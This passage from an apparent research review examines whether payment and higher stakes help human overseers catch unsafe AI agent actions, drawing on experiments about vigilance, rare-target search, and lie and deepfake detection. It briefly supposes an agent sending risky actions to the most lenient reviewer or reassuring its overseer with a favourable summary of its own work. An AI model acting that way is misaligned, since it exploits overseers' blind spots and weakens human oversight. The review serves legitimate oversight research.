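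Help from an AI system can also weaken a person's incentive to investigate. *Does AI Help or Harm? (2026)* analyses advice given before a person decides how much to find out independently. The advice adds information but also changes how much the person investigates, and in some cases the final decision is worse than it would have been without the advice. An agent's reassuring summary of its own work could affect an overseer in the same way.

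### How higher stakes can fail

Four mechanisms could prevent higher stakes from improving detection or could make detection worse. Researchers can tell these mechanisms apart by recording both how long people spend checking and which actions they block.

| Mechanism | Time spent checking | Sensitivity | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Rises | Unchanged | Training helps where money does not |
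| Limited attention | Unchanged in total | Rises for high-stakes actions, falls for others | Fewer actions to review would help |
| Choking under pressure | May rise | Falls at very high stakes | Moderate stakes work better, especially for practised judgements |
| Loss of intrinsic motivation | Falls under small payments | Falls | Large payments may make up for the loss, and effort may stay low after payment ends |

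If an overseer lacks the skill to recognise a danger, *d* is zero, and so is *p* × *d* × *L*, however large the loss. A large loss may still frighten her into blocking more actions, which would raise both her detection rate and her false alarm rate. Camerer and Hogarth warn that strong incentives may make unskilled people perform worse. Stakes also can't improve detection much if nearly everyone already spots the danger. They should help most on tasks where trying harder produces better results.

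The effect of limited attention is harder to predict. If a person's capacity for attention is fixed, higher stakes can only redirect it, so an overseer who watches database commands more closely will watch outgoing emails less closely. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, tested this idea on data from earlier experiments. They reasoned that someone with a fixed capacity could give a task the same attention for a small reward as for a large one, so a larger reward for the same judgement should not make her more accurate.

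In one of the experiments, participants saw 100 red and blue balls and judged whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct answer earned them a chance of winning a cash prize. They were right 67% of the time when that chance was 5%, and 75% of the time when it was 95%, so they evidently paid more attention when the chance was higher. Caplin and colleagues found similar results for recognising shapes. When participants judged the size of an angle, though, larger rewards did not clearly help. Participants may have already reached the limit of what they could see for a small reward, or improving further may have taken more effort than the rewards were worth. Neither explanation addresses how long someone can keep watching for a rare event, which may limit oversight more.

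Choking means performing worse because the stakes are high. Camerer and Hogarth trace the idea to work by Yerkes and Dodson in 1908, and note that professional basketball players make a smaller share of their free throws in playoff games. Arousal can make people self-conscious about something they normally do automatically, or make them apply effort where habit would work better. An experienced reviewer might sense at a glance that a command is dangerous, then talk herself out of that judgment because the stakes are high. Pressure could also lead her to overrule a reliable automated warning, because following it may not feel like doing her job.

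Payment can also weaken a person's own reasons for being careful. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of a check at 50 cents and doing the job properly (*w*) at 60 cents, so she checks without any reward. Her employer then offers $1 for each catch, which adds an average of 0.08 cents to the value of a check. If the offer makes checking feel like badly paid piecework and *w* falls to 40 cents, she stops. A much larger payment could get her checking again, but if the employer later withdrew it, she might check less than she did before anyone paid her. AI may make this problem worse. Holstein and colleagues cite evidence that working with AI can reduce people's intrinsic motivation even when it improves their results.

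Crowding out is a theory about rewards, so it doesn't necessarily apply to danger. Someone who learns that strangers' medical records depend on her next click may care more about checking properly, in which case *w* would rise with the stakes.

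## What happens to performance when experiments pay for it?

On average, paying people for good performance improves it slightly or not at all. But that average combines tasks where a few cents greatly improved performance with tasks where payment worsened it. Overseeing an AI agent involves both kinds of task, so the average is little help unless we know which tasks the participants did.

### Where payment helped and where it hurt

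The 74 experiments that Camerer and Hogarth reviewed compared people who earned nothing, a little, or a larger amount for doing well. Payment most often left average performance unchanged, as in 27 entries on their list. It raised the average in 22 entries and lowered it in nine. (A few experiments appear twice because payment affected their tasks differently.) In the remaining entries, either no answer counted as better than another or something else changed along with the payment. The sample wasn't random, because Camerer and Hogarth used experiments they already knew, plus articles from four economics journals. They allow that readers may treat the result as "an informed essay".

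Most of the entries with no change concern bargaining, trading or choices between gambles, which have little in common with checking an agent's work. Payment made a difference more often in judgement, memory, problem solving and clerical work, which are more like oversight. It improved performance in about 15 of those entries, made no difference in about five and worsened performance in about eight.

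The table gives results from four of the experiments, by Kahneman and Peavler, Libby and Lipe, Glucksberg, and Ashton.

| Task | Measure | No pay or low pay | Higher pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering which word went with a digit (Kahneman and Peavler) | Correct answers | 18% | 55% |
| Recalling accounting checks from a list of 28 (Libby and Lipe) | Checks recalled | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| Recognising those checks on a new list (Libby and Lipe) | Checks recognised | 15.8 | 16.3 |
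| Solving an easy problem, with a visual clue (Glucksberg) | Solutions | 26 | 30 |
| Solving a hard problem that needs an unusual idea (Glucksberg) | Solutions | 22 | 16 |
| Rating bonds without a decision aid (Ashton) | Correct ratings | 4.64 | 5.58 |
| Rating bonds with a decision aid (Ashton) | Correct ratings | 6.38 | 6.04 |

Kahneman and Peavler got the largest gain by paying five cents instead of one for a correct answer. Participants' pupils also widened slightly more for the five-cent answers, a physical sign of effort. However, each participant could earn one cent for some words and five for others, so some of the gain may have come from giving the one-cent words less attention. Salthouse, Rogan and Prill found a similar pattern when people had to remember two sequences at once. Participants recalled about 20% of a sequence that earned them nothing and 80% of one that earned them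 four cents. In both experiments, participants may have shifted limited attention toward the items that paid more.

Libby and Lipe's participants spent about three minutes longer on the task when they earned money for each item. The extra time helped them recall accounting checks but hardly helped them recognise ones they had already seen. Someone overseeing an AI may recognise a dangerous command on sight, but she may have to recall what could go wrong with a plan. If the accounting result carries over, stakes should help her more with reviewing plans than with recognising dangerous commands.

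Ashton's participants predicted companies' bond ratings from three financial measures, and some also had a score as a decision aid. The chance of a large prize made people without the aid more accurate and people with it slightly less accurate. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen found a similar result when they gave participants a formula that predicted students' honours correctly 70% of the time. Paid participants relied on the formula less and did a few percentage points worse. Both results fit the concern that higher stakes can lead people to overrule a reliable aid, though Ashton's paid participants still got more ratings right with the aid than without it.

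Introducing a small performance payment affected performance more often than raising an existing one. Riedel, Nebeker and Cooper asked people to copy data from questionnaires onto forms. A bonus made them faster and more accurate, but a bonus five times as large as the smallest had no greater effect. If oversight works the same way, the largest difference may be between studies with flat pay and studies with any performance pay. But none of these bonuses resembled the loss of a job or a company's database. Camerer and Hogarth could not tell whether people respond differently to losses and gains, and they note that ethics committees strongly object to experiments in which participants lose money.

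Payment often made performance more consistent even when it didn't improve the average. In an experiment by Fiorina and Plott on committee decisions, higher pay cut the variance of the outcomes from 20 to 7, while the average moved only a little. Camerer and Hogarth think payment often does this by reducing extreme responses from people who weren't really trying. Greater consistency could matter for a team of overseers even if its overall detection rate stayed the same, because an agent that learned which reviewer approves everything could send its risky actions to that person. But among Ashton's participants who had a decision aid, the variance nearly doubled with payment.

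Participants also try to look good when nothing depends on their answers. In one experiment, 31% of people said they would buy a product such as a juicer, but only 9% bought one when the offer was real. Similarly, an overseer in an unpaid study might refuse a doubtful action because refusing looks responsible, but approve the same action at work, where refusing would delay her own project.

Camerer and Hogarth also summarise a 1996 draft by Bonner, Young and Hastie that covered a wider range of experiments and sorted them by task. Payment often helped on tasks that needed little skill and where effort improved the result, such as enduring pain, spotting typing errors and doing clerical work. The evidence was weaker for memory and judgement, and the reviewers found essentially no benefit for problem solving. The type of payment, such as a fee per item or a prize for the best performers, made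 little systematic difference. Bonner and Sprinkle (2002) report in *The effects of monetary incentives on effort and task performance* that a later review by Bonner and colleagues, from 2000, covered 85 experiments.

Spotting typing errors is the closest of these tasks to reading an agent's commands, at least when any careful reader would see the danger. (The next section covers watching for rare threats.) Finding a hidden flaw in working code is more like problem solving. A review by Jenkins and colleagues, which Camerer and Hogarth also describe, combined 47 studies of pay at work or on similar tasks. In the 41 that measured how much people produced, higher pay mostly increased output. Only six measured the quality of the work, and pay had a weak effect on it. An overseer paid a bonus for each action reviewed might therefore review more actions without catching a larger share of the unsafe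 ones.

### An average close to zero

Camerer and Hogarth counted results without combining them statistically, so several small gains that each looked like chance would have counted as no effect. Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, combined 1,568 estimates from 44 studies in economics journals. The studies measured performance in too many ways for a direct comparison, so the researchers converted each estimate to a partial correlation:

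*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *df*)

*t* is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and *df*, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of observations left over after estimating the effect. A *t* of 2 gives a correlation of 0.10 with 400 degrees of freedom and 0.30 with 40. A correlation of zero means no relationship between payment and performance.

The average was 0.046, which the researchers class as negligible. They also found signs that it was too high. Economists expect payment to work and may hesitate to publish results that contradict this expectation. A result is conventionally called statistically significant when *t* exceeds 1.96. In a narrow band around that value, 29 estimates fell just above it and only four just below, although the two numbers should be about equal without selection. One correction method implied that significant positive results were almost three times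 as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Most methods lowered the average to about 0.02.

Laboratory experiments were the exception, with an average correlation of about 0.07 after adjustments for publication bias and study design. This is a small effect. If half the participants in an experiment receive performance pay and half don't, a correlation of 0.07 corresponds to a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations between the two groups. If performance follows a bell curve, the average paid participant does better than about 56% of the unpaid ones, compared with 50% if there were no effect and about 52% if the correlation were 0.02.

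*The effect of financial incentives on performance* (Garbers and Konradt, 2014), an earlier review by psychologists, found a larger average gain of 0.32 standard deviations across 116 studies of individual incentives. By the same calculation, the average paid participant would do better than about 63% of unpaid ones. Cala and colleagues point out that none of the earlier psychology reviews corrected for publication bias. The reviews also cover different research. More than three-quarters of the economics estimates come from field experiments, where researchers have less control over other influences on behaviour.

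Neither average applies directly to overseers. Of the 1,568 estimates from economics, 63% concern either school or university grades (540) or good deeds such as giving blood or donating to charity (444). Another 437 come from games and only 147 from work. To earn a reward for better grades, a student has to change her habits over several months, while an overseer has to read the command in front of her. Payment may therefore make an overseer read more carefully even if it fails to change a student's habits.

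An average can also hide opposite effects, as Glucksberg's results show. Payment raised the number of solutions to the easy problem from 26 to 30 and lowered the number for the hard one from 22 to 16, so the total barely changed, from 48 to 46. Paid participants were also faster on the easy problem, averaging 3.7 minutes instead of 5.0, and slower on the hard one, averaging 11.1 minutes instead of 7.4.

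Cala and colleagues looked for such differences. They recorded dozens of features of each estimate, including whether the task was appealing and whether it was mental or manual, and found that few of them mattered much. The size of the reward made no clear difference. Neither rewards nor threatened penalties had an effect reliably different from zero, so the researchers could not show that penalties worked better. These results are evidence against the idea that payment has large effects everywhere that happen to cancel out. But the researchers did not record whether trying harder could improve the result, the distinction that matters most in the smaller reviews. Their category of mental work does not capture it, because it includes both looking for a typing error and solving an unfamiliar puzzle.

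### A month's income for a right answer

Most of these experiments offered a few dollars at most, which may have been too little to make people think harder. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this possibility in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions with no performance pay. They then answered two questions of a different type for a bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30 or $130), which they received if they got a randomly chosen one of the two right. The larger bonus exceeded the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

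The researchers took steps to convince students that the bonus was real. The instructions explained that the laboratory strictly forbids deceiving participants, and a reminder of the bonus appeared just before the paid questions. Two-thirds of the amounts that students later recalled were exactly right.

The questions tested four well-known errors in reasoning:

- **Ignoring base rates.** In one problem, 1% of women have breast cancer. A test detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer is about 7.8%, but most people give a much higher figure.
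- **Failing to look for counterexamples.** A friend says that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. The cards on the table show 3, 8, green and brown. To test the claim, one has to turn over the 8 and the brown card, but many people turn over the green one.
- **Trusting a first impression.** A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, not 10.
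- **Anchoring.** Students had to say whether a quantity was above or below an arbitrary number, and then estimate it. The arbitrary number tends to pull the estimate towards itself.

The base-rate and card problems each came in an abstract version and a more intuitive one that used simple counts or a familiar setting. The table compares students who could win the standard bonus with students who could win the very large one. Its last column gives the largest improvement consistent with the data (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

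| Task | Extra time with the large bonus | Correct with the standard bonus | Change with the large bonus (percentage points) | Largest plausible gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First impressions | 35% | 38% | +10 | 18 |
| Base rates, abstract | 47% | 11% | −3 | 4 |
| Base rates, intuitive | 52% | 25% | +8 | 18 |
| Card problem, abstract | 30% | 19% | −5 | 3 |
| Card problem, intuitive | 28% | 59% | +3 | 14 |

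Only the gain on first impressions was statistically reliable. On the anchoring questions, students took 24% longer with the large bonus, but the arbitrary number influenced their estimates as much as before. Response times rose by about 40% across all the tasks, so the students evidently believed the bonus was real and tried harder, but the extra effort helped little on most questions.

Enke and colleagues suggest that thinking longer helps people reject a wrong first impression but doesn't give them a method they lack. Someone who doubts that the ball costs 10 shillings can check the sum and see the mistake, but someone who doesn't know how to combine a base rate with a test result could spend an hour on the problem and still not solve it. Among students with the same bonus, an extra minute on a question was associated with a rise of only about one percentage point in the chance of a right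 answer. The large bonus hardly changed students' confidence.

The breast cancer problem has the same structure as deciding whether to trust an automated warning. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are unsafe, and a monitor flags 80% of the unsafe actions and 9.6% of the safe ones. A flagged action then has a 7.8% chance of being unsafe. An overseer who thinks the chance is 80% will block far too many actions, and the results from Nairobi suggest that raising the stakes for her won't correct her estimate. The card problem resembles testing an agent's code, where a useful test is one that could prove the code wrong.

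Rewording the problems made more difference than multiplying the bonus by 100. With the standard bonus, the share of correct answers rose from 11% to 25% when the base-rate problem was stated in counts, and from 19% to 59% when the card problem was about checking drinkers' ages in a bar. The bar version also told students to imagine they would lose their job if they failed to enforce the law, but the researchers attribute the improvement to the familiar setting. Overseers who struggle to interpret a warning may therefore benefit more from a clearer warning than from a larger penalty.

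Specialists tended to overestimate these effects. Before seeing the results, 68 researchers and students with training in experimental economics predicted how pay would affect each task. On average, they expected the standard bonus to improve performance by about 25% over no bonus, and the large bonus to improve it by another 25%. Of the predictions that fell outside the margin of error around the true result, nine in ten were too high.

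The study's strongest evidence is on the difference between a small and a large bonus, because students were randomly assigned to one or the other. Everyone answered the unpaid questions first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with no bonus. The confidence intervals also don't rule out a useful gain on the intuitive problems. More importantly, every question was short and included all the information needed to answer it. Students didn't have to stay alert through hundreds of harmless commands or decide whether to open another file. The large bonus couldn't give students knowledge they lacked, but the experiment didn't test whether it would keep a capable overseer attentive.

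Very large rewards can also lower performance, as Dan Ariely and colleagues reported in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009). Enke and colleagues describe that experiment as a test for choking under pressure on tasks of creativity, memory and motor skill, such as fitting pieces into frames and throwing darts. The students in Nairobi did slightly worse on the two abstract problems when they could win a month's income, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Choking may therefore depend on the task, and neither experiment tested whether fear of a bad outcome makes an overseer worse at reading an agent's commands.

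### Finding a rule and applying one

A more recent series of experiments studied how people work out what to look for, separately from how they look for it. In *Can Cognitive Discovery Be Incentivized With Money?*, Osborn Popp, Newell and colleagues (2025) used eight cards that differed in shape, size and colour. A hidden rule divided the cards into two groups. For example, it might put all the large shapes in one group, or all of them except the white square. Participants guessed which group each card belonged to, learned whether they were right, and tried to work out the rule.

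In one experiment, 418 people made 16 practice guesses and then took a test on all eight cards. Their test scores determined their chance of winning $10. A perfect score gave people about a 6% chance in the group with the lowest incentive and a 50% chance in the middle group, so it was worth an average of about 60 cents or $5, respectively. The researchers also varied the number of practice guesses and how they paid the bonus. Higher incentives did not improve performance in any of their five experiments on discovering the rule.

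In a sixth experiment, the researchers told participants the rule, then showed them 24 cards at a time and asked which group had more. Participants took much longer and did slightly better when a correct answer paid more. Osborn Popp and colleagues conclude that it is easier for money to affect how persistently people apply a known rule than to produce a new insight. The stakes were small and the participants were online workers, so the experiments don't rule out effects from a much larger reward or from weeks of study.

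Higher stakes might make an overseer apply a list of forbidden actions more consistently. But if nobody has described a kind of harm, she has to discover what makes an action unsafe. If that work resembles the card experiments, telling her about the new danger would help more than paying her to find it. Even with a known rule, participants' accuracy rose much less than the time they spent, so a study that measured only reviewing time would overstate the benefit.

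Skill also affects whose performance improves with payment. Bonner and Sprinkle describe an experiment by Awasthi and Pratt in which people with and without performance pay judged problems involving probability and costs. Everyone with performance pay worked longer, but only people who scored highly on a test of analytical ability made fewer mistakes. According to Camerer and Hogarth, payment cut the error rate from 44% to 21% in that group, but only from 46% to 41% across all participants.

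The pattern also appeared in a longer study, in which Bonner and colleagues had participants do mental multiplication for 90 hours over 12 weeks. Incentives led everyone to spend more time on the task, but only the more skilled participants also worked more intensely. The more skilled improved on two measures of performance and the less skilled on one. Practice can sometimes replace money entirely. Camerer and Hogarth guess that one session of practice at a task improves performance about as much as doubling or tripling the pay.

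People who choose performance pay also differ from people assigned to it. Bonner and Sprinkle cite an experiment by Chow in which participants who chose a contract with performance targets were more skilled than those who chose a flat rate, and did better than those assigned the same contract. Laboratory experiments usually assign people to tasks without considering their skill, and some participants may give up because they expect to fail. High stakes might therefore improve performance more at a company that hires capable reviewers than these experiments suggest. But many people who oversee AI agents are ordinary users, and nobody checked whether they could recognise a dangerous command before asking them to approve one.

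## Does payment help people notice rare threats and detect deception?

Payment tends to make people more alert during short periods of monitoring, but it seldom makes them better at spotting a lie or a fake. Both findings matter for AI oversight because an overseer may have to notice one unsafe action among hundreds of safe ones and question an agent's account of what it has done.

### Why people miss rare things

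People who watch for occasional signals detect fewer of them as time passes, a pattern called the vigilance decrement. In experiments published in 1950, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that moved in steps and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They became less likely to notice these double jumps over time, much as Anthropic's testers blocked less often late in a session.

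People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This prevalence effect became well known through a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in which participants did an artificial baggage-screening task, looking for tools against a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

How often each kind of target appears matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An overseer could have the same problem even if unsafe actions were fairly common overall, because any one type, such as a leaked password or a deleted backup, might be very rare.

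Whether stakes can help depends on why people miss rare targets. People may need strong evidence before they report a target (a high criterion), and a heavier penalty for misses should make them report on weaker evidence. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) also discusses other explanations. Fleck and Mitroff reduced misses by letting participants correct their last answer, which suggests that some misses happen because people answer "nothing there" out of habit. But Hout and colleagues found that people still missed rare targets more often than common ones when such slips were very unlikely and participants could not stop searching early. Hon and Tan argue that rare targets take more effort to keep in mind.

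More recently, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Their study, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 members of the public search for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. If they are right, stakes could help by giving people a reason to stay focused on the task.

Most other remedies have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Detection increased in only one attempt, where the researchers mixed in short bursts of trials in which targets were common and told participants whether their answers were right. False alarms also rose, so participants may have become more willing to report a target without getting better at seeing one. *Reducing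 the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) still describes the effect as particularly stubborn.

### Paying people to stay alert

*Rewards Transiently and Automatically Enhance Sustained Attention* (Trach, deBettencourt and colleagues, 2025) traces the finding that performance pay can improve vigilance to a 1964 experiment by Bergum and Lehr. But better overall performance doesn't mean that performance declines more slowly over time, and later experiments measured the two separately.

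In 2014, Michael Esterman and colleagues gave four groups a ten-minute task in which photographs faded into one another every 0.8 seconds. Participants pressed a key for each city and did nothing for each mountain, and one photograph in ten was a mountain. One group received no reward, one could finish sooner by doing well, and two earned money for accuracy. All three rewards improved sensitivity (*d′*) compared with no reward, but sensitivity fell over the ten minutes at about the same rate in all four groups.

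Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, suspected that the decline continued because the rewards were running out. If each mistake costs 25 cents, a participant has $18 at stake at the start, $9 halfway through and almost nothing at the end. They compared this with an arrangement in which the whole $18 depended on a single mountain outlined in green. Participants believed it could appear at any moment, but it always appeared after the ten minutes that the researchers analysed, so the full amount was at stake throughout that period.

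The table shows how quickly sensitivity changed in four groups of 17 or 18 people, each of whom did the task twice.

| First task | Change in *d′* per minute | Second task | Change in *d′* per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 |
| One large loss | −0.11 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| No reward | −0.11 | One large loss | 0.00 |
| One large loss | −0.03 | One large loss | +0.02 |

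A fall of 0.08 per minute adds up to 0.8 over ten minutes. For someone who starts with a *d′* of 3.3 and a criterion midway between the two curves, misses would rise from about 5% to 11%. The threat of a large loss prevented this decline in all three groups that faced it in their second task. Of the two groups that faced it in their first task, one declined sharply and the other showed no reliable decline. The group that declined had started unusually well, which left more room for its performance to drop. The researchers think people may also need some practice before a large stake can prevent the decline.

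The large loss reduced the decline in sensitivity over time, but it did not reliably raise average sensitivity above the level reached with small losses. This is evidence against the theory that attention is a resource that gets used up, since such a resource should not last longer because $18 is at risk. Esterman and colleagues favour the view that people keep comparing the task with other things they could think about, and let their minds wander once the task seems less worthwhile. They also cite an experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues in which participants' performance declined over two hours, then recovered when the researchers offered a reward.

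The single large loss resembles an overseer's situation more closely than a series of small ones, since approving one action can result in a deleted database. But these participants saw a mountain about every eight seconds and knew that the costly one would appear within minutes. An overseer may go weeks without seeing an unsafe action and can't be sure that one will ever come. If she comes to believe that none will, the stake will no longer seem constant to her, even if the possible loss is large.

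Frequent rewards may also improve attention without people weighing the costs and benefits of paying attention. Trach and colleagues interrupted an attention task about every 20 seconds with a choice between two shapes, one of which was more likely to earn a reward. The reward did not depend on how well participants were paying attention, and in the first experiment it was only stars and a point on the screen. Across two experiments with 161 people, attention still improved for some seconds after a reward. In a third experiment with 135 people, attention improved similarly after rewards that participants received without making a choice.

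Frequent bonuses may therefore help partly by briefly raising arousal. An overseer guarding against one rare loss would not get that boost while she waited. A study that pays a few cents after each correct decision could overestimate how attentive she would be at work, even though much more is at stake there.

### Paying more for rare targets

Rewards can also change how readily people report a target. In *Homo economicus in visual search*, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) varied how often a familiar target appeared in a cluttered scene and what participants gained or lost for each kind of answer. Participants detected a smaller share of targets when targets were rarer, but larger rewards for detection restored their performance. According to Hadjipanayi and colleagues, under the payoffs that worked well, participants lost more points for a miss than for a false alarm and gained more for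 finding a target than for correctly reporting that there was none.

A model in which people maximise expected reward accurately predicted participants' behaviour, which suggests that the payoffs mainly shifted their criterion. Under the threshold formula given earlier, a large enough penalty for misses can offset the rarity of targets, but it also increases false alarms.

Other experimenters, including Clark and Gilchrist, and Won and Leber, did not find that rewards could overcome the effect of rarity. Hadjipanayi and colleagues got a result in between. They recruited 36 people online for each experiment, paid them £4, and let them earn points towards entries in a £25 lottery. Participants had to remember three possible targets. Among the displays that contained a target, 70% had the common one and 10% had the rare one. In one experiment, participants earned seven points for finding the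 rare target and one for finding the common one. In another, they earned two points for every correct answer.

Participants found the rare target faster and missed it less often when it earned seven points, but they still missed it more often than the common one. The researchers had set the points so that frequency times reward was the same for both targets (0.1 × 7 = 0.7 × 1). People who cared only about expected points would therefore have given both targets equal priority, but these participants gave more weight to frequency than to reward.

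Speed and overall misses were similar in the two experiments, so the extra points seem to have shifted attention towards the rare target without increasing total attention, which fits the idea that attention is limited. This evidence is tentative because the comparison was unplanned and involved two separate groups. A few more entries in a £25 lottery is also a weak incentive. Hadjipanayi and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which points brought the end of the task closer and participants lost points for missing targets. In that experiment, the prevalence effect disappeared. Finishing sooner may motivate people more than a small chance of money, though participants in that experiment could also search each display for as long as they liked.

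It is easy to mistake a change of criterion for a change of sensitivity in experiments like these. The usual formula for *d′* assumes that the bell curves for safe and unsafe items have the same width. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, cite evidence that this measure can mislead when prevalence changes, and that a measure called *d*ₐ works better:

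*d*ₐ = √(2/(1 + *s*²)) × (*z*(detection rate) − *s* × *z*(false alarm rate))

Here *s* is the width of the curve for harmless items divided by the width of the curve for dangerous ones. The evidence favours a value of 0.6 for X-ray screening. Suppose a screener detects 77% of threats with a 10% false alarm rate, then becomes more cautious about raising alarms and detects 54% with a 1% false alarm rate. Her *d′* rises from 2.0 to 2.4, which wrongly suggests that she has become better at telling threats from harmless items, while her *d*ₐ stays at 1.8. Conversely, if a reward made her more willing to report threats, *d′* would fall even though she could see them just as well.

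Payment may help less when people need a better way to search. Nowakowska and colleagues examined whether people move their eyes to the places where close inspection would help most. People generally do this inefficiently, and their strategies improved with practice but not with financial incentives. A reviewer who reads the wrong parts of a long log may therefore benefit more from learning where to look than from a bonus.

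### Lies and deepfakes

Most people judge whether someone is lying only about as well as chance, and trying harder can make them worse. In *Genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration … or is it?* (2007), Porter, McCabe and colleagues showed 150 undergraduates videotapes of 12 people describing highly stressful experiences. Half of the accounts were invented. Students in the high-motivation group were less accurate than the others.

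In *Detecting deception* (2007), Porter and colleagues at Dalhousie University offered some students a payment and also told them that few people are particularly skilled at catching liars, so money was only part of the students' motivation. They may also have been trying to prove that they were among those few. Porter and colleagues' result is unusual, since money made no significant difference in five other experiments on judging people, including work by Ambady and colleagues and by Nowicki and Richman.

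Forrest and Feldman suggested that effort could backfire because motivated observers concentrate on a speaker's words and neglect the more revealing nonverbal signs. An overseer who reads text has no face to watch, but she could make a similar mistake by studying an agent's explanation closely when the list of files it changed would be more revealing.

Having the right information can matter far more than effort. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) devised an incentive that predicted when people would lie. Judges who knew about the incentive and also saw how the speakers behaved distinguished lies from truth almost perfectly. They succeeded because they knew something they could not have learned from the speakers' behaviour, though real motives are rarely so informative.

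Deepfakes, which are realistic images or recordings made or altered by AI, pose a similar problem. In *Fooled Twice* (2021), Köbis and colleagues had 210 people judge whether videos were genuine. Neither offering them money for accuracy nor telling them why deepfakes matter improved their detection. They tended to mistake fakes for real videos and overestimated their own ability.

People's mistakes help explain why payment didn't help. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* reports that people accept 60% to 75% of real videos as genuine, and cites Köbis and colleagues as finding that people accept high-quality deepfakes at a similar rate. Someone who accepts 70% of both has a detection rate and a false alarm rate of 30%, so her sensitivity is zero. Paying her to be suspicious could lower her criterion for calling a video fake, but she would then reject more real videos as well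 as more fakes.

How well people detect deepfakes depends heavily on the quality of the fake. In an experiment by Korshunov and Marcel, people detected 71% of lower-quality deepfakes and 24% of high-quality ones. *Is this real?* (2026) reports accuracy between 58% and 89% in studies of video. For still images of faces, some studies found accuracy no better than chance, and others found 60% to 65%. Extra effort could plausibly help people detect a clumsy fake, which has visible flaws, but it is less likely to help with a good one. Based on an experiment, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* likewise concludes that a warning does not enable people to look closer and see the irregularities for themselves.

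### News and scientific claims

Payment has had clearer benefits when people judge written claims. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,364 people in the United States (*Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, 2023). Participants judged whether political headlines were accurate, and some could earn up to $1 for correct answers. In the first experiment, with 462 participants, the bonus raised the average score from 10.4 to 11.0 out of 16.

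That small gain came mostly from people becoming readier to believe true headlines that suited the opposing party, and no other kind of headline showed a reliable change. Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, found a different kind of gain. Each of their participants in the United Kingdom judged one Facebook post about science and could leave the page to look things up. Some were offered double their fee for a right answer, an extra £0.70 in the first experiment. That experiment included well-known news sources, while the second used sources that few participants knew.

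| Study | Measure | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues, experiment 1 | True headlines favouring the other party judged accurate | 38% | 52% |
| Rathje and colleagues, experiment 2 | Same | 38% | 56% |
| Rathje and colleagues, experiment 4 | Same | 35% | 49% |
| Panizza and colleagues, experiment 1 | Posts judged correctly | 78.2% | 80.1% |
| Panizza and colleagues, experiment 2 | Same | 64.6% | 71.2% |

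In Panizza and colleagues' first experiment, which analysed 2,384 people, the gain of 1.9 percentage points was not statistically reliable. The second analysed 3,003 people and found a reliable gain of 6.6 points. People who recognise the BBC can rely on its reputation, so they have less reason to investigate. With unfamiliar sources, the typical participant spent 33 seconds on a post without the bonus and 48 seconds with it. Participants with a bonus also searched elsewhere more often.

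With Rathje and colleagues' bonus, participants rejected fewer true stories but did not catch more false ones. In oversight terms, the bonus reduced false alarms without raising the detection rate, which is still an improvement in sensitivity. A similar bonus might stop reviewers who dislike AI tools from blocking harmless actions, without helping them spot dangerous ones.

Paid participants might only have been guessing what fact-checkers would say, rather than reporting what they believed, so Rathje and colleagues tested a group without a bonus in the fourth experiment. This group read a short text about the value of accuracy and was promised feedback on how they had done. They accepted 44% of the true headlines that favoured the other party, compared with 35% for the control group. This gain was more than half of the improvement that money produced. Some overseers may likewise be able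 to judge better and only need a reason to do so.

### When there is something for effort to find

These experiments suggest that payment helps when extra effort can change what a person knows or how fairly she uses that knowledge. Panizza and colleagues' participants could consult other websites, and Rathje and colleagues' participants could set aside a dislike of the other political party. Someone watching a convincing deepfake has no other source to consult, and setting aside a bias may not reveal the fake. The attention experiments also fit this pattern, because a mountain is easy to recognise and a person who keeps her mind on the task will usually notice it.

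*Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* (2024), however, reports that partisan belief was resistant to payment for correct answers. In the study, 350 online workers judged 20 short messages about politics, society and science, half of which contradicted the published research they were based on. Participants received either a flat $1.50 or the same fee plus ten cents for each correct answer. The maximum bonus was therefore $2, twice that in Rathje and colleagues' experiments.

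Participants' prior knowledge may explain the difference. The messages concerned findings few people would have heard of, whereas Rathje and colleagues used real political news, some of which may have been familiar. Setting aside a bias helps a person only if she has some other basis for her answer; otherwise she just replaces a partisan guess with a neutral one. This would also limit how much stakes help an overseer who distrusts an agent but knows nothing about the system it is changing.

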